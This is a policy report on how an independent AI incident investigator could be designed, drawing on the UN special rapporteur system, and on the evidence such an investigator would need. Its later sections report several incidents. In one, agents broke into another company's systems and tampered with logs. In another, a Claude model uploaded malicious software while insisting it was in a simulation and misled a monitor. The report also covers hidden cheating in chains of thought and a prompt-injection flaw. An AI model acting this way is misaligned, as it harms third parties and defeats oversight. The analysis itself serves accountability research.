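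The Algerian draft called the experts' independence "absolute in nature" but said their mandates limit their prerogatives. On this view, states should not tell experts what to conclude but can make rules about how they work. Under the code, experts may not accept payment or gifts from governments or anyone else for their UN work. They must stay within their mandate, report a government's response fairly, and show the government their conclusions before publishing them.

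States had mixed reasons for wanting this. They had created the first mandates assuming that the experts would investigate other countries, and some pushed back once they realised that they could be investigated too. Tomáš Husák, the ambassador who ran the 2006 review, thought most states had questioned the experts' independence. Limon and Piccone found that too simple, because a government can fairly object to an expert who goes beyond the mandate or ignores its reply. The same rule can serve either motive. It is reasonable to ask an education expert who comments on air strikes to stay within the mandate, but a government that bombs schools would make the same request to avoid scrutiny.

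The Council left enforcement to the experts themselves. Governments and others can complain about an expert's working methods under an "internal advisory procedure". A small committee of fellow experts runs it and can advise a colleague but not dismiss one. Some states would prefer an ethics committee that works more like a court. Limon and Piccone warned that this could intimidate the experts into censoring themselves, but added that self-regulation is justified only if it is credible and transparent. Of the 437 proposals that states made about the experts in the Council's 2011 review, 154 concerned the experts' independence and accountability, while 75 concerned governments that did not cooperate.

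A developer that complained about an AI investigator would probably not accept a ruling from the investigator's close colleagues, and the dead woman's family might not either. A panel of retired judges could hear complaints about procedure, such as a claim that the investigator ignored the company's reply. The panel should publish its decisions and be able to order the investigator to print a correction. It should not be able to rewrite a finding, because companies would then treat every complaint as an appeal.

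### Who pays for the work

In 2014 Limon and Piccone wrote that the UN spent less than 3 per cent of its regular budget on human rights work and less than 0.5 per cent, apparently of the same total, on the special procedures. The regular budget comes from dues that all member states owe, so a government cannot direct its share to an expert it prefers. The system also relies on voluntary donations, which donors can earmark for particular mandates. A government could, for example, pay for an assistant to the expert on torture and give nothing to the expert on business. This would change how much the UN could find out about each subject, even though the government had not influenced any finding.

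Experts also get help from outside the UN. An expert who is a professor can use university researchers, and a foundation may pay for a meeting or an assistant. Ashwini K.P. acknowledged the law clinics that helped with her report on racism and AI, but no rule requires experts to disclose all such support. Limon and Piccone called for more transparency about UN and outside money, and for a larger regular budget so experts would need fewer earmarked donations.

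The regular budget has since become less reliable because states pay their dues late or not in full. In June 2025 Volker Türk told the Council's president that, for the second year in a row, his office could not deliver everything the Council had asked for. His letter (OHCHR, 2025) lists 13 activities the office could not deliver and five it could deliver only in part. The cancelled work included five regional workshops on children's safety online. A workshop on lawsuits that companies and officials use to silence critics took place online without interpretation, and the report that should have followed it was dropped. Türk also noted that the whole UN Secretariat had to plan for a 20 per cent cut to its regular budget in 2026.

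*Independent Special Procedures under attack amid reprisals, sanctions, and de-funding*, a statement to the Council in early 2026 by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, called the effect of funding cuts on the experts disproportionate. CIVICUS was also worried that the UN might merge or abolish mandates in the name of efficiency. A state that dislikes the experts can benefit without attacking any of them, because paying its UN contributions late leads to cuts that affect everyone.

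### Charges of politicization

Critics of the special procedures say that politics decides which countries the experts investigate, and there is a good deal of evidence for this. The 1969 resolution that created a working group on the territories Israel had occupied passed with the support of fewer than half the states taking part (13 in favour, one against and 16 abstaining). The present mandate on those territories, which dates from 1993, directs the special rapporteur to investigate Israel's violations, does not mention violations by Palestinian groups, and lasts until the occupation ends. The Council has never created a country mandate for China or the United States. In October 2022 it voted 19 to 17 against debating a UN report on abuses in the Chinese region of Xinjiang.

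Defenders reply that thematic experts, who are not confined to one country, make up for some of this. But the first thematic mandate was partly the result of political manoeuvring. Argentina lobbied hard against a country mandate on its disappearances, arguing that it would be discriminatory, and states settled on the worldwide working group instead.

A special rapporteur's findings about a country can be accurate even if states were biased in voting to investigate it. But readers who judged governments by the number of UN reports about them would get a distorted picture. An AI investigator could create a similar distortion by examining only American companies, because their Chinese competitors would appear safer even if every report was accurate. The investigator should therefore have to open a case whenever an incident meets a published threshold, such as a death in which an AI system may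 have played a part, regardless of which company built the system.

Blocs also shape the thematic mandates. In 2014 the Council created a post for an expert on the human rights effects of unilateral sanctions, over the objections of Western members, which impose many of them. The sponsors of a mandate choose the question it examines, even though the expert can reach conclusions they dislike.

Critics also object to the number of mandates. Limon and Piccone found that mandates are "notoriously difficult to discontinue", and that adding more without more staff could weaken the whole system. Supporters answer that new mandates cover people the others had missed. Both can be true, and the cash crisis has made the critics' point harder to dismiss. A new rapporteur on AI would compete for the same OHCHR staff as the experts on torture and disappearances.

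The last criticism is that some experts behave as campaigners. A Western diplomat told Limon and Piccone that experts who seem to want to make a name for themselves and "follow the news" tend to have limited influence. The reply is that publicity is almost the only pressure an expert can apply, and that a mild description of torture is no more accurate than an angry one. This defence does not cover an expert who condemns someone before hearing the evidence, because the accused then has little reason to cooperate.

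### Immunity from lawsuits and arrest

The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, a 1946 treaty, protects "experts on missions" from arrest and from legal action over what they say or write as part of their work. The treaty predates the UN's special rapporteurs, and the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, later gave two opinions on how it applies to them.

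The first concerned Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian whom a UN human rights body had asked to write a report on young people's rights. Romania said he was ill and would not let him travel to Geneva to present it. It also argued that the treaty did not protect an expert in his own country. In December 1989 the judges unanimously advised that the treaty covered special rapporteurs even if they were not UN staff, were not travelling and were citizens of the state concerned. The opinion settled the legal question but did not free Mazilu. The Romanian government fell a week later, for unrelated reasons.

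The second concerned Param Cumaraswamy, the rapporteur whose recommendations Northern Ireland largely carried out. In 1995 a legal magazine quoted him on whether businesses had been manipulating the courts in Malaysia, his own country. Companies and lawyers sued him there for defamation and eventually claimed more than $100 million. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, certified that Cumaraswamy had been speaking as a rapporteur, but the Malaysian courts did not treat this as conclusive.

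In April 1999 the International Court of Justice advised, by 14 votes to one, that Cumaraswamy was immune. It said Malaysia's government should have passed Annan's finding to its courts, and the courts should have dealt with immunity first. The opinion was unusually strong because the treaty obliged Malaysia and the UN to accept it as decisive. The judges also reminded UN experts to take care not to exceed their functions. The immunity belongs to the UN, and the Secretary-General can waive it when keeping it would obstruct justice.

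A large AI company could easily afford to bring a lawsuit like the one against Cumaraswamy, so an investigator without UN immunity would need other legal protection. Developers that agreed in advance to visits could also promise not to sue over findings made in good faith, and the investigator's funders could pay for insurance against lawsuits from companies that had made no such promise.

### The sanctions on Francesca Albanese

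Francesca Albanese, an Italian lawyer, has been the special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories since 2022. In a 2024 report, she found reasonable grounds to believe that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza. In a 2025 report, she accused major companies of complicity, including Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir and Google's parent, Alphabet. The United States imposed sanctions on her in July 2025. She was the first independent UN human rights expert it had sanctioned, according to *Trump Administration Weaponises Sanctions Against Human Rights* (Firmin, 2026).

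The US government acted under an executive order about the International Criminal Court (ICC), which prosecutes individuals for war crimes and genocide. It accused Albanese of bias and of supporting ICC investigations of Israelis and Americans. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, accused her of antisemitism and of support for terrorism. He also objected to her letters to American companies, which he called threatening, and to her recommendation that the ICC investigate company executives. Rapporteurs routinely write to companies, so his objection to the letters matters a good deal to anyone who plans to write to American AI developers.

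The sanctions bar Americans and American companies from doing business with her. Firmin, who strongly opposes them, writes that she can no longer use credit or debit cards, that she has lost her apartment in Washington, and that Georgetown University ended her affiliation as a scholar. The sanctions affect her even outside the United States because so many international payments pass through American institutions.

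Albanese's husband and daughter challenged the sanctions in a Washington court. On 13 May 2026 a judge ruled that the sanctions violated her right to free expression. Albanese said the ruling "gives me respite" (Common Dreams, *'Albanese Has Done Nothing More Than Speak!' Judge Blocks Trump Sanctions*, 2026). The government took her off its sanctions list but added her again on 27 May, after an appeals court suspended the ruling.

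On 15 June the appeals court let the government enforce the US sanctions on Francesca Albanese until the court decides the case. It did not rule on whether the sanctions are lawful (Ben-David, 2026, *Francesca Albanese loses legal bid to maintain suspension of US sanctions*). Hillel Neuer of UN Watch, which had filed a brief in the case, called the order a victory and wrote that two judges had signalled that Albanese's free speech claim was unlikely to succeed.

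In a separate case, a federal judge in New York ruled on 23 November that the government may not punish Americans for sharing information with the ICC, three Palestinian human rights groups or Albanese. Earlier rulings had protected only the people who sued, but this one covers all Americans, according to *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine* (Hurowitz, 2026). The ruling does not take Albanese off the sanctions list.

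Critics object to Albanese's conduct as well as her conclusions. At a meeting in Doha in February 2026, she referred to a "common enemy of humanity" in remarks about Israel, according to Ben-David. Albanese said she had meant the system that enabled genocide, not Israel. More than 40 members of the House of Lords asked the British government to call for her resignation. In March the UK joined France and Germany in expressing concern and called for an investigation into a series of her comments. These critics think an expert who talks this way cannot judge Israel fairly and makes it easier for Israel to dismiss even well-founded findings.

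Her defenders reply that the sanctions punish her for reporting grave crimes. Firmin notes that she and her daughter have received death threats, and that two American human rights groups stayed away from the ICC's annual meeting for fear of breaking the sanctions. CIVICUS told the Council that such attacks undermine all the experts' work, as well as the activists and victims who cooperate with them.

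Someone could believe that Albanese should resign and still oppose the sanctions. An inquiry that hears both sides, roughly what the British government asked for, should decide whether she broke the code of conduct. Sanctions let a government she has criticised in her reports punish her without that inquiry. However, her fellow experts run the UN's only regular procedure for such complaints, and critics who already distrust the system are unlikely to accept their decision.

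The court opinions on Mazilu and Cumaraswamy are of limited help here because they protect an expert from arrest and lawsuits, and a government can sanction an expert without using either. The ruling in Albanese's favour in May relied on American free speech law, not on the 1946 treaty.

### Conflicts of interest on the UN's AI panel

An AI investigator would also face pressure from companies, which pay for much of the expertise in the field. The UN has already faced this problem with its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess research on AI's effects but have no legal powers to investigate.

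More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, with no more than two of any nationality, and the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 in February 2026 to appoint them for three years. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the United States called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained, citing a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated.

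Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the UN's AI panel, but broadly agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance. Four of the 40 members nevertheless work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The panel would lose useful knowledge if it excluded them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended experts with no direct ties to industry or government, but suggested allowing up to three specialists with industry ties in each working group.

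Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues noted in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not published any individual member's declaration. It had named its funders, but not the amounts or conditions of their funding. The funders were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector. Tucker and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They were more concerned that its first report concentrated on the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, which are also the research interests of some of its best-known members, without explaining how it had chosen its priorities.

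Critics without ties of their own are hard to find in this field. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Both disclosed these ties beneath the article.

On 21 September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on a single incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. During an evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief presents this as a failure of basic cybersecurity and, more worryingly, as evidence that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions.

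Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged the conflicts, according to the headline. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, wrote that the UN had dealt with them before the appointments. Officials assessed members' declarations before nominating them and, where necessary, agreed on safeguards such as recusal from particular decisions.

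A conflict of interest is a reason to check someone's work, but it does not prove the work wrong. The brief was critical of OpenAI, so any ties to its funders do not seem to have led to a favourable assessment. But an interest can also push an expert towards criticism. A donor to one developer might welcome a harsh report on a rival, and a foundation that worries about losing control of AI might support researchers who share that worry. Without published declarations and recusals, outsiders cannot tell whether any member with a relevant tie helped write the brief.

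Kahl examines a related problem, using the example of Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel. Bengio also sat on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British research programme funded by government, industry and philanthropists. The programme awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, for a project he leads. The British government said that the advisory board had no role in choosing grants, and Kahl makes no allegation against Bengio. Kahl argues that each institution checks its own decision, but nobody may be checking how one expert's many roles interact.

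For an AI investigator, the rules on conflicts need to be specific enough to apply within a day of an incident. In the hospital case, they might look like this:

| Candidate's connection | Decision |
|---|---|
| Worked for the developer in the past three years, or owns its shares | Exclude |
| Works for a competing developer | Exclude, because a damaging report could win the competitor customers |
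| Runs a university laboratory that uses the developer's free computing time | Exclude from this case, but allow to investigate other companies |
| Works for a charity funded by one of the developer's investors | Publish the tie, and exclude if the charity depends on the money |
| Has criticised the developer in public | Publish, and exclude only if the candidate has already said what caused the death |

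The investigator's office should publish these decisions together with the names of the team. The European Medicines Agency already publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, so the UN would not have to invent a system.

### Who should appoint an AI investigator

The United States and China, the states with the most influence over AI, are rivals. Together they hold roughly 90 per cent of the computing power behind the leading AI systems. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026) gives this figure without naming the two countries. Each would distrust an investigator backed by the other. If an American company built the hospital's system, the US government might object to a Chinese investigator on security grounds, and China might dismiss an American's report as a whitewash.

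| Who appoints | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| States, through a body like the Human Rights Council | The investigator can claim the support of many governments | Governments can trade votes, block a critic or favour a friend of their own companies |
| A technical body, such as a group of science academies | It can judge whether candidates understand the technology | Its members may depend on the same companies and funders, and the public cannot vote them out |
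| A lottery among people on a vetted roster | Nobody can pick a particular person for a particular case | It cannot correct a biased roster, and may pick a weak team |

Appointment by states is probably the part of the rapporteur model that would suit an AI incident investigator least. The United States voted against a UN panel that only assesses research, so it would probably not welcome a UN appointee who wanted to read an American company's logs. Governments might also agree on the candidate who worried them least.

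A technical body would be better at judging candidates' skill. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, asks its members to nominate people for its study panels. Its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* acknowledges that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent the panel is. In AI, the problem goes beyond individual panel members, because industry pays for much of the research in the field from which an academy would draw its candidates.

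A lottery has an advantage that neither of the others can offer. Many courts assign cases to judges at random so that nobody can choose a friendly one, and an AI investigator could be chosen in a similar way. Imagine a roster of 60 people from which each incident gets a random team of three. If a company had managed to get six sympathetic people onto the roster, the chance that at least two of them would end up on a given team is:

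(15 × 54 + 20) ÷ 34,220 ≈ 2.4 per cent

The numerator counts the teams with two or three of the six, and the denominator counts all possible teams. A company that had won over a selection committee could have a much better chance. But if half of the roster were sympathetic, the chance under the lottery would rise to 50 per cent, so the lottery protects against a few bad choices but not against a roster that leans one way overall.

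The best arrangement would probably combine expert vetting with selection by lot. Science academies would vet the roster, and governments, companies and patient groups could object to a name publicly, with reasons, but not veto it. After an incident, the office would remove anyone with a disqualifying tie and draw the team from those left. It would make separate draws for an AI engineer, an experienced investigator and a specialist in the setting, such as an emergency doctor, because a single draw could leave out one of these skills. Citizens of the developer's home country could serve on the team but not lead it, since excluding Americans and Chinese altogether would deprive the investigator of too much expertise.

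UN special rapporteurs are unpaid, and copying that practice for AI incident investigations would be a mistake. An unpaid AI engineer would need another income, which might well come from an AI developer. The team should be paid for each case at a rate that lets members take leave from their jobs.

Tucker and colleagues recommend that the UN panel use pooled or ring-fenced money so that no government's donation is tied to a particular report. An AI investigator could go further and collect an annual payment, fixed by a formula, from every participating developer before anyone knows where the next incident will happen. A company could still refuse to pay after a critical report, so the office would need a reserve large enough to finish every open case.

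Sanctions would be harder to guard against, because the investigator's own rules cannot bind a government. An American engineer might be afraid to send evidence to an investigator on the sanctions list. The November ruling should give some reassurance, but it concerns one executive order, and the government could appeal. The office could at least keep its money and a full copy of the evidence outside the country where the developer is based. Each lead investigator should also have a deputy of another nationality who is ready to take over the case the same day.

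## The evidence an AI incident leaves and the access needed to read it

After every serious AI incident, investigators would need to establish what happened, which system did it, why, who could have prevented it, and whether it could happen again. The evidence consists mostly of computer records held by several organisations, whereas plane crash investigators can collect wreckage. Some of the evidence disappears as soon as the model has answered.

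### Five questions and who holds the answers

In the invented hospital case, the hospital and the developer would hold most of the records between them.

| Question | Records that help to answer it | Who probably holds them |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Prompts and outputs; tool calls (the model's requests to other software) | The hospital and the developer |
| Which system did it? | Exact model version and settings; system prompt | The developer, and the hospital for anything it set up itself |
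| Why? | Written reasoning, change log, training data, weights | The developer |
| Who could have prevented it? | Safety-test results, monitoring alerts, internal messages | Both, though the developer has most of the test results |
| Could it happen again? | The same model, to rerun; tests of any fix | The developer |

The investigator would start with the prompt, which contains everything the hospital's software sent to the model, and the output, which is the ranking the model returned. Together they would show whether the model had received the correct oxygen reading.

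Finding out why a model went wrong usually requires records that users never see. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives two examples. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, blamed a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. A month earlier, an OpenAI update had made the model GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, might have combined to cause this. An outsider without a dated list of the changes would have had little chance of identifying this possible cause.

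To decide who could have prevented the death, the investigator would need to find out what people knew beforehand. A monitoring alert that nobody opened for three weeks suggests a different failure from no alert at all. Developers are starting to produce more such evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), for example, describes new monitors that halt a test when a model probes the limits of its test environment.

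The hospital could therefore say more about what happened than about why. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026), in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, found that AI systems are opaque and that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy them. The hospital could be blamed for the incident even though the developer had most of the evidence about its cause.

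METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own questions for outside investigators in July 2026. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators need to run the models, interview staff and read full transcripts. A transcript records each step of a run, including the model's inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and outputs.

### Three types of cause

Ezell and colleagues borrow their approach from aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the result of a chain of causes that may run from a management decision to a pilot's mistake. They divide the causes of incidents involving AI agents into three types.

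| Type of cause | What it covers | A possible example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding (the ordinary software that connects a model to its users and tools) | The training data included few patients with low oxygen and no other symptoms |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | The hospital's instructions did not say whether urgency mattered more than waiting time |
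| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making and action | The model treated an oxygen level of 82 per cent as normal |

The four cognitive errors occur at successive steps. The model might have overlooked the oxygen reading, an error of observation. It might have noted the reading but misjudged what it meant. It might have recognised the danger but still ranked patients by arrival time. Or it might have decided to put the woman first but printed the list in reverse order. Ezell and colleagues use these terms to describe flaws in behaviour, without assuming that an AI agent has a human-like mind.

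System and contextual factors make a cognitive error likely. The error comes last and is the easiest of the three types of cause to see, but different organisations can fix the factors behind it. The hospital could rewrite its instructions in an afternoon, while only the developer could retrain the model. Some causes fit more than one type, and Ezell and colleagues suggest choosing whichever makes the remedy easier to find.

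They also match each type of cause to the records that could reveal it. A user's prompt can help identify only contextual factors, and a change log only system factors. The model's written reasoning, responses and actions, along with details such as timestamps, can help identify all three types, so an investigator should ask for these records first.

Ezell and colleagues give EchoLeak as an example of an incident with too little public evidence. This flaw let a malicious email trick Microsoft's Copilot assistant into revealing confidential data, and Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. The public information showed that the scaffolding had not blocked the email or the leak, but not whether the model had failed to recognise the email's instructions as untrustworthy or had recognised this and followed them anyway. The first fault might require better labelling of outside text,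 and the second might require different training, so an outsider could not judge whether Microsoft had fixed the right thing.

To avoid this, they propose that every incident report include some of the information and that companies keep the rest for investigators who request it.

| | In the incident report | Kept, and shared on request |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and of each piece of software around it, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
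| The system | Exact version, non-sensitive settings, and links to public documents | Training methods, test results and a change log for each version |
| Tools | What each tool is, what it lets the agent do, and what it records about the user | What the agent tried to do, what the tool sent back, any errors, and how the agent got access |

For severe incidents, they add secure access to the model itself, possibly on the company's premises.

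This is a good list of what to ask for, but even complete records might fit several explanations of an incident. Ezell and colleagues say researchers have only a preliminary understanding of how some system factors lead to bad behaviour. They also note that there is no secure channel for sharing such sensitive records, and that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse them.

### What each level of access allows

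*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) defines three levels of access that an investigator may have to an AI system. Black-box access covers only the system's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds records of how an organisation used the model, such as logs and system prompts. White-box access adds the weights, the training data and the process that produced them.

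| | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who typically has it | An outside regulator or investigator | The organisation that deploys the model | The developer |
| Collect | Inputs, outputs and timing | Logs, prompts, tool calls, settings, and the documents the model could look up | All of these, plus weights, training data and training logs |
| Preserve | Dated transcripts and the version number the provider reports | Dated copies of logs, documents and settings | Signed copies of weights and datasets, with a history of the model |
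| Reconstruct | Test for patterns, or build a substitute model that behaves similarly | Match logs to events, and replay inputs through the parts within reach | Rerun the model and examine its internal activity |
| Attribute | Usually cannot separate a fault in the model from a fault in its inputs | Can test causes in the prompt, documents or tools | Can look for causes in the training data, or compare the weights with a sound version |
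| Confidence | Low | Medium | High |

In one invented example, an AI assistant at a financial firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider, with white-box access, links the behaviour to corrupted training examples. The firm finds that a suspicious document in its database doesn't reproduce the behaviour, and that its policy checks ran as configured. The regulator can show a harmful pattern, but not whether it came from the model or from its inputs. It then learns that the provider has already updated the model. All three could be competent and honest and still reach different conclusions.

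Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that these levels are simplified, because an investigator may get the weights without the training data, or the logs without the system prompt. Even with white-box methods, an investigator finds indications of a cause but seldom proof. Nobody has yet evaluated Dehghantanha and Homayoun's procedure on a set of real investigations.

A special rapporteur looking into the hospital death would begin with black-box access at best. The hospital could provide grey-box access by sharing its logs, prompts and settings, if its contract with the developer allowed it. With the hospital's cooperation, the rapporteur might be able to settle, even without the developer's help, whether the cause was a bad reading.

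The investigator would also have to collect the evidence in the right order. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank it from the quickest to disappear to the most durable:

1. the model's working memory on the chip
2. the full text the model received, including instructions and retrieved documents
3. messages passing between the model and its tools
4. the memory of the computer running the agent
5. logs of requests and responses
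6. the collection of documents the model can search
7. saved records of the agent's actions
8. the weights
9. the training data and its history

The first three are usually lost unless someone was recording them before the incident. The last two will probably survive for years, but the developer holds them. So the organisation that first notices the harm often cannot get the evidence that would best explain it.

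### Reruns, retired models and deleted logs

An AI failure may be harder to reproduce than the failure of a medical device, which an engineer can test on a bench. Many AI models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a different answer each time. The answer can also depend on settings, on documents that have since changed and on updates by the provider.

Suppose the hospital's model misreads the patient's oxygen level in 2 per cent of runs. If the investigator reran her case ten times, the chance of seeing no error at all would be:

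0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82 per cent

A developer could truthfully report that it had tried ten times and failed to reproduce the error. The investigator would need about 150 reruns for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once. Even then, a rerun would prove only that the model can make the mistake, and the investigator would still need the log from the day of the incident to establish that it did.

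Reruns also need the same model, and providers sometimes update or retire one without telling customers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated record tying an output to the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. The developer could start by calculating a hash of each model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights change, and depositing it with an outside body on release. The investigator could then confirm that the weights being tested were the ones released. It would be harder to prove that those weights had produced the ranking, because the developer's own software would probably have written the log entry.

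Companies may have a good reason to delete logs, which can contain medical details or private conversations that would be exposed if someone broke into the company. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic normally stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default. A hospital might well want such an agreement to protect its patients, but the developer would then have no log to give the investigator. The hospital could solve this by keeping its own copy with the patient's medical records. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for riskier uses, even before anything has gone wrong.

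Where logs survive, the investigator often has to rely on a copy from the company under investigation, which may leave something out deliberately or by accident. An AI agent may also interfere with the records. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs in the events leading to the break-in at Hugging Face, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of three outsiders who investigated. The investigator should therefore compare an agent's logs with records the agent could not reach, such as the network records of a hospital that used it.

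Investigators who get access to evidence can't always publish it. In their full report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the text notes. Anthropic was more restrictive when METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Readers therefore had to take much of the support for METR's conclusions on trust.

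Many models write out a "chain of thought" before they act, and it can be very revealing. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI models that wrote about cheating on a task before doing it. But the text may not describe the process that produced the action. If developers penalise a model for writing about cheating, it may learn to cheat without mentioning it. An investigator who took the written reasoning at face value could then miss the real cause.

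### The Claude incidents of 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left them connected to the real internet. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything, so they could not have complained to an investigator.

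In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developer intends). It wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model, an internal research model, had stopped its attack after recognising that a target was real.

In September Anthropic published a much longer assessment that revised this account. It reported a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. Preparing for an outside investigation helped uncover it, because staff found it while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other case as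 severe.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and in July Anthropic had largely taken this at face value. For the September assessment, its researchers tested the claim in several ways:

- They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself. The copies judged 79 per cent of it to be a sign of a real system, but the model had clearly done so for only about 1 per cent of its actions during the incident.
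- They paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. It admitted this possibility much less often after committing itself to the plan. When it thought nobody would read the answer, it admitted the possibility about twice as often, in 27 per cent of answers compared with 13.
- They edited the transcript to make the surroundings look more real and reran the model from that point. At one key moment, this raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. It went ahead about as often as before.
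- They used tools that try to interpret the model's internal activity. In 19 per cent of the actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the tools detected a signal that they were real.

When the researchers inserted a plain statement that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 always abandoned its original route, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's words.

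The reruns also made the research model's behaviour look less encouraging. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had originally backed off, it backed off again within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. Someone with only the original transcript would have seen the model recognise a real company and stop, but could not have known how unusual that was.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action alone does not show that a model is misaligned, and that closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly found benign explanations. In this case, closer study weakened the initial benign explanation. An investigator should be ready for either result and wary of any account of a model's motives that a company publishes within days of an incident.

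Anthropic could not find a single root cause, but it disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5. Only one was given early exercises meant to teach appropriate limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic released the other, which had done slightly worse in alignment tests but which employees found much more usable. It now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises had a median score for biased reasoning of 2, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale where 10 is worst. This experiment is the strongest evidence about the cause in the assessment, and nobody outside the company could have run it, because it required retraining the model.

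Outsiders could check only some of these findings from what Anthropic published.

| Question | What Anthropic examined | What it published | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many incidents were there? | 481 million transcripts | Totals and a description of the search | Almost nothing |
| What did Mythos 5 do? | The full transcript | The transcript | Most of it, especially if the affected organisations shared their own records |
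| Did it believe it was in a simulation? | Its reasoning, answers to questions, reruns and internal activity | Percentages, charts and excerpts | The reasoning; the rest would need the same model, and in part its weights |
| What did the other models do? | Their transcripts | Timelines and excerpts | Very little |
| Did training cause it? | Training records and a specially trained version | Rates, charts and excerpts | Nothing without Anthropic's help |
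| Who left the connection open? | The test setup, with Irregular | An account of a misunderstanding | Nothing without both companies' messages and contract |
| Could it happen again? | Newer models in simulated versions of the incidents | How often each model acted harmfully | Part of it, using a simpler testing tool that Anthropic has released |

In one simulated scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. The automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the models would act this way in ordinary use.

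An outsider would want to examine a weakness in the search for other incidents. Anthropic used Claude to review the transcripts, and its own tests showed that Claude's reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer. One of its monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's explanation that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The search might have missed similar cases for the same reason, although it is somewhat reassuring that it found the four known incidents again.

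Checking a random sample by hand would be of limited help. If an outsider read 3,000 of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found no new incident, the rule of thumb used earlier for the hospital tests would still allow a rate of up to 0.1 per cent, or about 9,200 transcripts. A better check would be to remove the reasoning from the transcripts, search them again with a different company's model, and read whatever that model flagged.

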